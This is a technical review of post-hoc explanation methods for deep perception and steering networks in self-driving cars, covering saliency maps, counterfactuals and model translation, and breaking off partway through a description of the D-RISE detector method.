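# Post-hoc explanations of deep perception networks in cars: saliency maps, counterfactuals and model translation

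## Automotive perception networks and the ways of explaining them after training

A perception network is a neural network that turns raw data from a car's sensors into a description of the scene around it, including where the pedestrians and vehicles are, what the signs mean and which part of the ground is road. The data come from cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual self-driving car as a chain of stages, in which perception comes first, followed by localisation (finding the car's own position), planning and control. The planner depends on the perception network's output, so it cannot brake for a pedestrian the network has missed.

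Engineers train a perception network on examples labelled with the right answers, rather than writing its rules themselves. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs come close to those answers. Even a small driving network has a few hundred thousand weights. Anyone with access can inspect them all, but nobody can tell from them why the network put a box around one pedestrian and not around another. Post-hoc explanation methods try to give that reason after training, without changing the network.

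### What the networks take in and give out

Sign classification is the simplest of the tasks. The input is a small picture cropped around a single traffic sign, and the output is one class from a fixed list. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) presents a benchmark of 51,840 images of German signs in 43 classes. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, did better on it than people did. The leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum lists an accuracy of 99.46% for the winner of the 2011 competition, 98.84% for the human test subjects, and 99.71% for a later network.

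An object detector takes in a whole camera image and returns a list of boxes that locate objects, each with a class ("pedestrian", "car") and a confidence score. A segmentation network classifies every pixel by scoring each possible class, so it outputs $n \times c$ scores for an image of $n$ pixels and a list of $c$ classes. These outputs are harder to explain than those of a sign classifier. One street image may yield thirty boxes, and an explanation has to focus on one of them. The object that matters most for safety may also be one that the detector missed, so it has no box.

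3D detection adds distance, size and direction. The input is often a LiDAR point cloud, a list of the points in space from which laser light came back, though camera images will also do. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, writes each detected object as

$$B = [x_c, y_c, z_c, l, w, h, \theta, \text{class}]$$

where the first three numbers give the centre of the box, the next three its length, width and height, and $\theta$ the direction in which the object points on the ground.

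End-to-end driving networks map sensor data directly to a steering command or a planned path, with perception taking place inside the network. The historical example is the NVIDIA network later known as PilotNet. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained it on recordings of human driving to map one image from a front camera to one number, $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres. They chose $1/r$ because $r$ is infinite when the car drives straight, whereas $1/r$ passes smoothly through zero between a left turn and a right turn. The network has about 250,000 weights, and no part of it is labelled "lane" or "car". Bojarski and colleagues noted that they could not cleanly separate the part that extracts features from the image from the part that steers. More recent systems usually output a planned path. Some of them, such as UniAD,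 contain recognisable modules for perception and prediction, but *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) still describes the whole class as mapping raw sensor input directly to a plan.

### Why a good test score does not settle safety

The sign benchmark shows the difficulty on a small scale. All its images come from about ten hours of daytime video that Stallkamp and colleagues recorded in Germany during three months of 2010. They kept thirty images of each physical sign, so the 12,630 test images show only 421 signs. A score of 99.71% is a fair estimate of how the network would do on more signs from the same drives, but not of how it would do at night.

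Larger datasets shrink this gap without closing it. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, point out that nobody can list every situation a car may meet, let alone test it. The world also changes after the data is collected. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, give the example of electric scooters. Many detection datasets contain none, and a detector trained on those would generally mistake the rider for a pedestrian. They also object to the averages that engineers usually report, because the standard metrics count a missed pedestrian close to the car the same as one far away, and a rare event with severe consequences hardly affects the score.

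Another problem is that a network can give the right answer for a reason that fails elsewhere. Suppose nearly every pedestrian in the training images stands on a zebra crossing. The stripes then predict pedestrians rather well, and a network that relied on them would score highly on a test set from the same streets. A pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general is called a spurious correlation.

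A driving planner can score well on a benchmark largely without using its camera images. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports an experiment on VAD, an end-to-end planner that receives camera images along with the car's own speed and state of motion. With blank images as input, the perception part of the network broke down completely, but the planned paths stayed almost as good as before. Setting the speed input to 100 m/s instead made the planner produce wildly impractical paths. The benchmark is partly to blame, because it compares the planned path with the one a human driver took in the recording, and the car's current motion already predicts that path well. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) also warns that a low error on this comparison is weak evidence that a planner reasons over the scene.

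Abrecht and colleagues add that two networks can reach the same score and have completely different weaknesses. Engineers want an accurate explanation mainly because it might reveal how such networks differ.

### Three kinds of explanation for one street scene

An engineer can make a network interpretable by design, for instance by making it output a readable intermediate step, or explain a finished network post hoc. Post-hoc explanation does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the network unchanged, but the explanation may not match the network. Explanations can be local, covering one input, or global, covering the network's behaviour over all inputs.

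An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network computes, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, most people will accept a heat map that highlights a pedestrian, even when the output depended on the stripes under the pedestrian's feet. Zablocki and colleagues warn that asking people to rate explanations risks selecting the most persuasive ones.

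Now take a concrete scene. A car approaches a junction. The traffic light ahead is red, a pedestrian stands at the kerb, and a network that can output only Stop or Go gives Stop. (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, worked with a network of nearly this kind, a classifier that sorts street images into "Move Forward" and "Stop/Slow down".)

A saliency map scores each pixel, region or LiDAR point by its influence on the network's output, and software lays the scores over the image as colours. Here the map might be bright over the traffic light and fainter over the pedestrian. If the map is faithful, that would settle some worries, for example that the network had reacted to an advertisement on a bus shelter. It would not show which property of the traffic light mattered. Jacob and colleagues use the same example to argue that it is useful to know the light mattered, but an engineer really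 needs to know that its red colour did.

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change in an image for the network to give a different output. If a network outputs Stop for a scene with a red light and a pedestrian at the kerb, the counterfactual is a second, realistic image, as close as possible to the first, for which the same network outputs Go. If turning the light green is enough, the colour was decisive. If the light stays red and erasing the pedestrian changes the output to Go, the network has a serious fault, because it stops for people at the kerb and not for the signal. It was right to stop in this scene, but it would drive through the red light at an empty crossing. Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, erased objects in this way to find out what a driver was reacting to. In one scene, removing a pedestrian changed the predicted action from Stop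 to Go, and they took the pedestrian to be the cause of the stop.

Both of these are local. Model translation aims at the rule that describes the network's outputs overall. An engineer runs the network on many thousands of images, records the outputs, and trains a readable model, such as a decision tree, to reproduce them. The readable model is a surrogate, and its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. For the Stop or Go network the surrogate might read: if the light is red, Stop; if it is not, but a person is on the road, Stop; otherwise Go. With a fidelity of 95% this rule would misdescribe the network on one image in twenty, and nothing in the rule would mark which ones. (The tree also needs "light", "red" and "person" as inputs, and a camera supplies only pixels.)

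This grouping comes from the review by Zablocki and colleagues, posted in 2021 and revised in 2022. They classed saliency maps and counterfactuals as local explanations, and model translation as a global explanation, along with the study of what single neurons and layers represent. Their table lists driving research for every kind of explanation except model translation. They knew of no one who had used model translation to interpret a neural driving system, but they thought engineers and regulators could benefit from it.

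Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* that the earlier review considered only vision-based methods for end-to-end systems. The empty entry therefore doesn't cover perception networks in cars with separate modules. Their own systematic review has a category for interpretable surrogate models.

### Who wants an explanation

Engineers want to find faults. They can run an explanation method on thousands of images, and they can tolerate one that is sometimes wrong because they can test a suspected fault by experiment before acting on it.

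A passenger has only seconds to take in an explanation, and mostly wants to know whether to trust the car. In user studies that Zablocki and colleagues cite, explanations increased trust more when they came before a manoeuvre than after it, and too much information made passengers anxious. Kuznietsov and colleagues set the stricter aim that users' trust should match what the car can do. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would work against that aim.

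Accident investigators study one event after it has happened. Liability may depend on what they find, so they want logs, exact inputs and as complete an account as possible of how the output arose, and they have weeks to read it. An assessor judges whether a car is safe enough before it goes on the road, so the assessor has no particular event to explain and must consider situations the car has not yet encountered.

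One of the standards assessors work with, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, or SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise when every part works as built but the system is not good enough for the situation. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a stop sign unlike any in the network's training data. The network fails to recognise the sign, and the car may not stop. The unfamiliar sign is called the triggering condition because it exposes the system's weakness. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles.

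The manufacturer assembles its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Researchers disagree on whether post-hoc explanations belong in it. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) argues that hazard analysis requires chains of cause and effect, which heat maps and input rankings cannot supply, however good they are.

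### The positions in dispute

The arguments for saliency maps are largely practical. The maps take little computation, some can be produced in real time as the car drives, and a person can read one quickly.

Defenders of counterfactuals reply that their evidence is better because it comes from testing the network itself, which gave a different output when the image was altered. In *Explaining vision-based driving models*, Zablocki (2025) rates counterfactual explanations as faithful and saliency maps as unfaithful, though he helped develop counterfactual methods.

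Of the three methods, model translation has been studied least in driving but is the most promising. Only a global rule covers images that nobody has examined, and an engineer could compare a written rule with the traffic code line by line.

Sceptics think safety should not rest on any of the three kinds of explanation. Some driving researchers lean this way. *CausalVAD* (2026) doubts that adding an unreliable explanation module to a network built on correlations is a viable path, and proposes changing the network itself so that it relies on causes. Sceptics can accept that heat maps have helped engineers find bugs. They object that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the fact and that the explanation can be wrong without anyone noticing, so the argument for letting a car onto the road has to hold without it.

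## Saliency maps for camera images and steering networks

An engineer can use a saliency map to get a first answer about whether a steering network relies on the road. Computing the map for a frame from a test drive often takes less than a second with the trained network. Bright pixels along the lane markings are reassuring, while bright pixels on advertising boards are a reason to investigate. The method requires no new labels or retraining, and a computer can repeat it on thousands of frames overnight.

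There is some evidence that highlighting the image regions behind a prediction helps people spot bad networks. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, so that it would learn to recognise snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which image regions counted towards each prediction, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The planted fault was crude, and the same people answered twice, so some may have thought harder the second time. A pedestrian detector that relies on zebra stripes would have the same kind of fault, and a good test score would not reveal it.

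Zablocki and colleagues cite three questions that an explanation may answer: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing one factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases led to different decisions. Saliency maps are used mostly to find the main factors. The many methods for computing them can highlight different parts of the same image.

### Methods that use the inside of the network

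The simplest map is the input gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented for image classifiers. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes it as a linear approximation. Let $S_c(I)$ be the network's score for class $c$ on an image $I$. Close to the actual image $I_0$,

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

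Each entry of $w$ is the rate at which the score changes with one pixel's value, and its absolute value is that pixel's saliency. One forward pass through the network computes the score, and one backward pass, the same procedure that training uses to adjust the weights, then computes the gradient for all pixels at once.

The weakness of gradient maps is that a gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the map shows the input as having no influence, even though the input alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a network already gives a probability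 near 1 that a traffic light is red, making the lamp slightly less red might not change the output, and the map would then show the lamp as having no influence.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path instead of taking one at the end. The path starts at a baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, and brightens in a straight line to the real image $x$. For a network $F$, pixel $i$ receives

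$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, which is correct. In general, the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference, and they advise checking the sum each time.

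The baseline is harder to choose for a car than for a photo classifier. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for every black pixel, so a pedestrian's black coat gets zero attribution however much the network relied on it. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend a baseline for which the output is close to zero, meaning that the network detects nothing, but for PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, an output of zero is a command to drive straight ahead.

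They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type to satisfy a short list of reasonable axioms. One of these is that two inputs with the same role and the same value should get the same score. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and themselves establish uniqueness under four different sets of axioms. This is good mathematical support for the formula, but the user still has to choose the baseline.

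Gradients with respect to pixels have another drawback, which matters in a busy street. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, showed that some popular refinements of them produce nearly the same map for "cat" and for "dog" when both animals are in the picture. Grad-CAM avoids this by working further up in the network. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where each learned filter responded. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of the last convolutional layer and $y^c$ the score for class $c$. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over all $Z$ cells of the map,

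$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

which gives one number for how strongly that filter pushes the score up or down. It then adds the feature maps together, weighted by these numbers, and discards negative values:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but the resulting map is coarse. For the common VGG network, it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, and a distant pedestrian can be narrower than that. Because of the ReLU, the map for a steering output also shows only one direction. If positive numbers mean left, it shows only what pushed the steering to the left, and the engineer has to flip the sign and compute a second map for the right.

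Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region of each saliency map and compared it with the object's true position in ImageNet photos. With their method, the network's top guess had the wrong class or a badly placed box in 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for a method based on input gradients. Their maps were therefore better at locating objects, but this is weaker evidence about what the network used, because a network can rely on an object's surroundings, and a map that correctly showed this would score worse.

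Layer-wise relevance propagation uses no gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output score as a fixed quantity of "relevance" and divide it among the neurons of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same in every layer. If neuron $k$ has relevance $R_k$, then neuron $i$ beneath it, with activation $a_i$ and connecting weight $w_{ik}$, gets

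$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Suppose $R_k$ is 0.9 and two neurons feed into $k$. If they contribute 2 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.3. If they contribute 2 and −1.9, the denominator is only 0.1 and they receive 18 and −17.1. These shares still sum to 0.9, but they would be far larger than the other values in the map. Users therefore add a small number ε to the magnitude of the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* did this for the last layer of a tissue classifier, with ε set to 1. In the example, that would reduce the shares to about 1.64 and −1.55. They would then sum to 0.08, so most of the relevance is lost and the total is no longer constant.

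Bach and colleagues acknowledged that a constant total does not guarantee a unique or meaningful result, and gave an example of a rule that keeps the total constant but makes little sense as an explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input, and showed that relevance propagation assigns them different scores. An engineer who restructures a network to run on another chip without changing its behaviour could therefore get a different map.

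### Methods that use only the outputs

The alternative is to change the image and measure how the output changes, without looking inside the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A drop in probability shows that the covered part mattered to the classification. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded most to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Part of an image can therefore strongly activate a feature map without having much effect on the output.

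Occlusion is easy to understand, but masking one part of an image at a time can mislead. Suppose a network gives a pedestrian a score of 0.90 when the head and legs are both visible. The score falls to 0.60 with the head masked, 0.70 with the legs masked, and 0.10 with both masked. Single occlusion gives the head $0.90 - 0.60 = 0.30$ and the legs $0.90 - 0.70 = 0.20$. These add up to 0.50, but masking both lowers the score by 0.80.

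The missing 0.30 comes from overlap between the head and the legs. Showing the head raises the score by 0.60 when the legs are hidden, from 0.10 to 0.70, but by only 0.30 when the legs are visible, because each part can partly substitute for the other. Single occlusion hides one part at a time, so it measures each part's effect only while the other is visible.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging over both situations. For a set $F$ of $M$ image parts, let $v(S)$ be the score when only the parts in $S$ are visible. Part $i$ receives

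$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$ if someone reveals the parts in random order. With two parts there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_{\text{head}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.60 + 0.30) = 0.45, \qquad \phi_{\text{legs}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.50 + 0.20) = 0.35$$

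These sum to 0.80, the full drop, because Shapley values assign half of the overlap to each part, whereas single occlusion assigns all of it to each.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed Shapley values as a general standard for such explanations, under the name SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only way to divide the score among the parts so that the values add up to the output, absent parts get nothing, and a part's value never falls when the network changes so that the part contributes more. Computing the exact values requires the score for every combination of parts, which means four images for a head and a pair of legs, but over a million for 20 regions. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample of the combinations.

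LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used for the wolves and huskies, is older than SHAP and closely related to it. An algorithm divides the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The software greys out random selections of them and runs the network on each altered image. It then fits a simple linear formula $g$ to the results, in which every superpixel has one weight. Formally, it looks for the $g$ that minimises

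$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is an altered image, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which superpixels are visible in it, and $f(z)$ is the network's output. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to images close to the original, and $\Omega$ limits how many superpixels the explanation may contain (ten, in one example with a photograph). The formula $g$ is a surrogate that approximates the network only near the original image.

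The user chooses how quickly $\pi_x$ falls off with distance, and this choice affects the result. If all four pedestrian images have equal weight, the best-fitting formula gives the head 0.45 and the legs 0.35, which match the Shapley values. It also predicts 0.975 for the unmasked pedestrian, whose true score is 0.90. If the image with both parts masked has almost no weight, the formula fits the other three almost exactly and gives 0.30 and 0.20, as single occlusion did. Intermediate weights give intermediate values. Lundberg and Lee derived a weighting for which this kind of fit always yields the Shapley values. It gives the fully visible and fully masked images infinite weight, so the formula has to match the scores of both.

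Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that describing an image as a list of patches limits what an explanation can show. If a classifier calls every sepia photograph "retro", no single patch is responsible, so removing patches cannot reveal the rule. It would be hard to explain how glare from a low sun or fog over the whole frame affects a driving network for the same reason.

### Why the maps disagree, and what they cost

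Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. An input gradient shows the effect of a very small change, and occlusion shows the effect of deleting one region. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both divide the whole difference in the network's output between the image and a blank one, but they divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, a baseline of zero for both inputs, and the values $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients raises both inputs together, so $x_1$ is always the smaller one and gets all the credit. Shapley values switch the inputs on one at a time and average over both orders, which gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

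The methods also differ in what they substitute for the removed part of the image. A grey square over a pedestrian's head probably never appeared in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the head is gone. SHAP is better in theory because it averages the score over what might have been there, given the rest of the image. That average is very hard to compute for images, so practical versions usually assume that the regions are independent, which is false for a head and the body under it.

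| Method | What the user needs access to | Network runs for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer and the layers after it | One forward and part of a backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Relevance propagation | Weights and all activations | One forward pass and one pass back |
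| Occlusion | Outputs only | One per position of the mask |
| LIME | Outputs only | One per altered image, often thousands |
| SHAP (for any network) | Outputs only | Up to $2^M$ for $M$ regions, fewer with sampling |

A carmaker that buys a camera with closed software can use only occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which are the slow methods. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image classifier. Hardware is much faster now, but each explanation still requires thousands of runs of the network. That is acceptable for studying an accident but far too slow for a live display in the car.

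All of these methods need one output number to explain. A steering network supplies exactly one, which is probably part of the reason why researchers applied saliency to steering so early. (Object detectors, with their dozens of boxes, need adapted methods.)

### VisualBackProp and the pixel-shift test

NVIDIA's engineers wanted a map that could run in the test car alongside PilotNet. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, designed one as a debugging tool, with the requirement that it should take less computation than the network itself. PilotNet has five convolutional layers, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer before it. VisualBackProp uses only the convolutional ones:

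1. The network processes the camera image as usual, and the software keeps the feature maps of each convolutional layer.
2. In each layer, the software averages all the feature maps into one.
3. It enlarges the averaged map of the deepest layer to the size of the map one layer closer to the image. Each value simply spreads over the patch of cells that fed into it.
4. It multiplies the enlarged map, cell by cell, with the averaged map of that layer.
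5. It enlarges the product and multiplies again, layer by layer, until the result has the size of the input image, and then rescales it to run from 0 to 1.

The idea is that deep layers filter out most irrelevant detail but are coarse, while shallow layers are sharp but respond to a lot of clutter. Multiplying their responses keeps a pixel bright only if every layer responded there.

The method took 2.0 milliseconds on average to produce a map on a laptop graphics processor, compared with 24.6 for relevance propagation, and the two methods' maps looked much alike. Maps made while a steering network was being trained on 190,000 images from a public driving dataset showed its response to lane markings emerging over 32 passes through the data. In one sharp bend, where the steering was wrong by about 21 degrees, the map highlighted poor visual cues. Later researchers tried to use such observations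 to warn of failures.

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, applied the method to PilotNet. Nobody had labelled any of the features that the maps highlighted. These included lane lines and the lower edges of other cars, but not a nearly horizontal line belonging to a crosswalk. On a street without markings, the maps highlighted the parked cars that bounded the roadway, and elsewhere they highlighted the grass at the edge of the road. One map highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a type that, as far as the engineers knew, had never appeared in the training data.

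The maps looked sensible, but the engineers also tested whether they were right. They divided each image into a salient part and a background. The salient part consisted of the pixels above a brightness threshold on the map, plus a 30-pixel margin because neurons in deep layers respond to wide areas of the image. They then shifted one part sideways, left the other in place, and gave PilotNet the altered image. If the map was right, moving the salient part should change the steering and moving the background should not.

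They did this for 200 images and plotted the median change in steering against the size of the shift. Moving the salient part changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as moving the entire image did. Moving the background had a much smaller effect.

This test provides real evidence because it measures PilotNet's output rather than anyone's opinion of the map, but it is less specific than it looks. With the margin, even a thin lane line becomes a band more than 60 pixels wide, and Bojarski and colleagues reported no comparison with a region of the same size chosen another way. A fixed shape covering the road ahead might have done as well. They also moved everything salient together, so the test cannot show whether the lane lines, the parked cars or the bushes mattered. A median over 200 images also gives little information about the unusual frame on which the map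 is wrong.

Such a comparison would have been particularly useful because of how VisualBackProp works. In the paper that introduced it, Bojarski and colleagues backed the method with a theoretical argument. They defined the contribution of a pixel $X$ with value $\gamma(X)$ by following every path $P$ from that pixel to the last convolutional layer:

$$\phi(X) = \gamma(X) \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} \frac{a_e}{a_e + b_e}\, w_e$$

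where $a_e$, $b_e$ and $w_e$ are the activation, bias and weight that belong to each connection $e$ on the path. They proved that VisualBackProp computes

$$\phi_{\text{VBP}}(X) = c \cdot \gamma(X) \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} a_e$$

with a constant $c$. The weights $w_e$ have dropped out. The authors argued that the difference is small when the filters are small, and left a closer study for later. The car photographed in the experiment by Zeiler and Fergus, with its conspicuous text and its decisive wheel, suggests that the difference can matter.

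The calculation also ends at the last convolutional layer, three layers before the steering command. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) raises this point and concludes that one can hardly say the map shows the regions that contribute to the output. Filling PilotNet's last three layers with random numbers would make the steering useless but leave the map unchanged. Researchers have built general tests of saliency methods on this idea. The pixel-shift experiment partly answers the objection, because the shifted images pass through the whole network. It indicates that in PilotNet, on typical frames, the places that activate the convolutional layers are roughly the places that affect the steering. Anyone applying the method to another network would have to repeat the experiment.

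*Deep Steering* (2017) applied a variant of the method to a different steering network and listed lane markings, nearby vehicles and the silhouette of a valley as key evidence. A valley's outline may well indicate where the road is going, or the correlation may be specific to the roads in the training data. A saliency map alone cannot show which. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later version of PilotNet that outputs a planned trajectory, so to compute a saliency map for it, one would first have to choose which part of the trajectory to explain.

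### Filtering the map by masking

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, suspected that some highlighted regions have no effect, and checked them one by one. Their steering network contains an attention layer that divides the image into a 10-by-20 grid, gives each location a weight so that the weights sum to one, and passes the weighted features to the part that steers. The weights already form a heat map. This heat map is not strictly post hoc, since the network needs the attention layer from the start, but the filtering of regions that follows is.

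Attention weights alone are a doubtful explanation. Kim and Canny compared them to human peripheral vision. The attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter, including trees and bushes where road signs often stand, and later layers may then ignore it. Sundararajan and colleagues had a related worry about networks with a memory, like this one, because information can reach the output through the memory without showing up in the attention weights.

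The filter works on connected regions of high attention, which the authors call blobs. The software scatters 500 random points over the image, more densely where attention is high, groups them into clusters, and draws an outline around each cluster. It then sets all pixels inside one outline to zero, runs the network again, and measures how much worse the steering prediction becomes. Blobs that make no difference disappear from the map. (The introduction of the paper describes the masking differently, as setting the attention weights to zero, and the two operations need not give the same result.)

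The data were three sets of recorded drives, about 16 hours in all. Kim and Canny called a blob spurious if it did not affect the network's output. They judged 62% of the blobs spurious on the dataset from Comma.ai and 58% on one from a Hyundai research centre, and gave no figure for the third, from Udacity. A blob that reflects a spurious correlation could well survive this filter, because the network may rely on it. The attention layer hardly reduced accuracy. With the best setting on each dataset, the average steering error was within about 0.1 degrees of that of the same network without attention.

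So roughly three in five highlighted regions contributed nothing to the prediction, in a map that a passenger or an investigator might have taken at face value. The exact share is uncertain because masking one blob at a time can miss redundant cues, as with the pedestrian's head and legs. If the left and right lane lines each suffice for steering, removing either one changes little, and the filter could delete both. The filter is also poorly suited to finding faults, because it keeps only blobs whose removal makes the prediction worse. Removing a blob that misleads the network improves the prediction, so the filter would discard the blobs an engineer is looking for. And since all the drives were recordings, the experiment could not show how masking a cue would have affected a car that was steering itself, where small errors build up.

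### One map for each driving quantity

A saliency map for steering mixes together everything a driver might react to. In *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments*, Sauer, Savinov and Geiger (2018) got more specific maps by training a network to predict six quantities instead: whether there is a red light, whether the car must make an emergency stop for an obstacle, the speed limit on a sign, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car's angle to the road, and its distance from the centre line. An ordinary control algorithm turns these into throttle, brake and steering. An engineer can therefore compute a Grad-CAM map for "red light" alone. They note that a map for the throttle would be much harder to interpret, because it would combine speed limits, red lights, cars and pedestrians.

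They used about 240,000 images from one virtual town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and published three maps. The "red light" map was bright along the outlines of the road and roadside structures, where traffic lights usually stand. One emergency-stop map was bright on the shadow of a pedestrian who was still out of view, and the other was bright on the lower body of a pedestrian in front of the car. The researchers suggested that legs and feet might indicate which way a person is walking.

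Each of these attractive readings has a less favorable alternative. Brightness along the roadside could mean that the network looks for a lamp in the right places, or that it has learned which street corners in the virtual town have one. Reacting to a shadow looks like foresight, but the network can't use that cue on an overcast day. Sauer and colleagues could have tested these readings by editing the scene, for example by removing the lamp and leaving the post, or by masking the legs, but they reported no such experiment. Each printed map also covers only one frame, whereas the "red light" output uses a sequence of 14.

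In a town the network had not seen in training, the car completed 93% of the simplest drives, which went straight ahead in familiar weather, while a rival system completed 97%. Sauer and colleagues investigated this gap and found that in one type of weather, the shadows of several trees on the street disrupted the network's estimate of the distance from the centre line, so the car occasionally drifted off the road. They published no saliency map for this distance estimate, so we can't tell from their results whether one would have revealed the fault earlier.

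## Saliency maps for object detectors and LiDAR

An object detector outputs thousands of numbers to explain, while a steering network outputs only one. For each camera image, a typical detector first produces a long list of candidate boxes, or proposals. Each has coordinates, a probability for every class and often an "objectness" score, the probability that the box contains any object. Software then drops the proposals with low confidence and removes duplicates, usually by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes the ones that overlap it heavily.

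Before computing a saliency map for an object detector, an engineer has to choose which output to explain, such as the class of one box, the position of its left edge, or the box as a whole. Position matters as much as class for driving, because if the detector labels a pedestrian correctly but puts the box in the wrong place, the planner may steer towards the real pedestrian.

Saliency methods built for classifiers are poor at explaining a single detection. Grad-CAM averages gradients into one weight per filter for the entire image, so if a filter responds to people, the map highlights every person in the street, whichever box the engineer asked about. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) found this problem with YOLOv3, a widely used detector, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*. LIME can be adapted to detectors, but it mainly explains the class of a box and not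 its location, according to *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024).

### D-RISE: random masks and matched boxes

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed D-RISE, which needs only the images that go into a detector and the boxes that come out:

1. The user picks a target box. The software writes it as a list containing the corners of the box, an objectness of 1, and a 1 for its class and 0 for all others.
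2. The software generates random masks, usually 5,000. Each starts as a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and every cell has an even chance of being visible or hidden. The software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount.
3. The detector processes each masked image and returns its proposals.
4. For each masked image, the software compares every proposal with the target and keeps the highest similarity.
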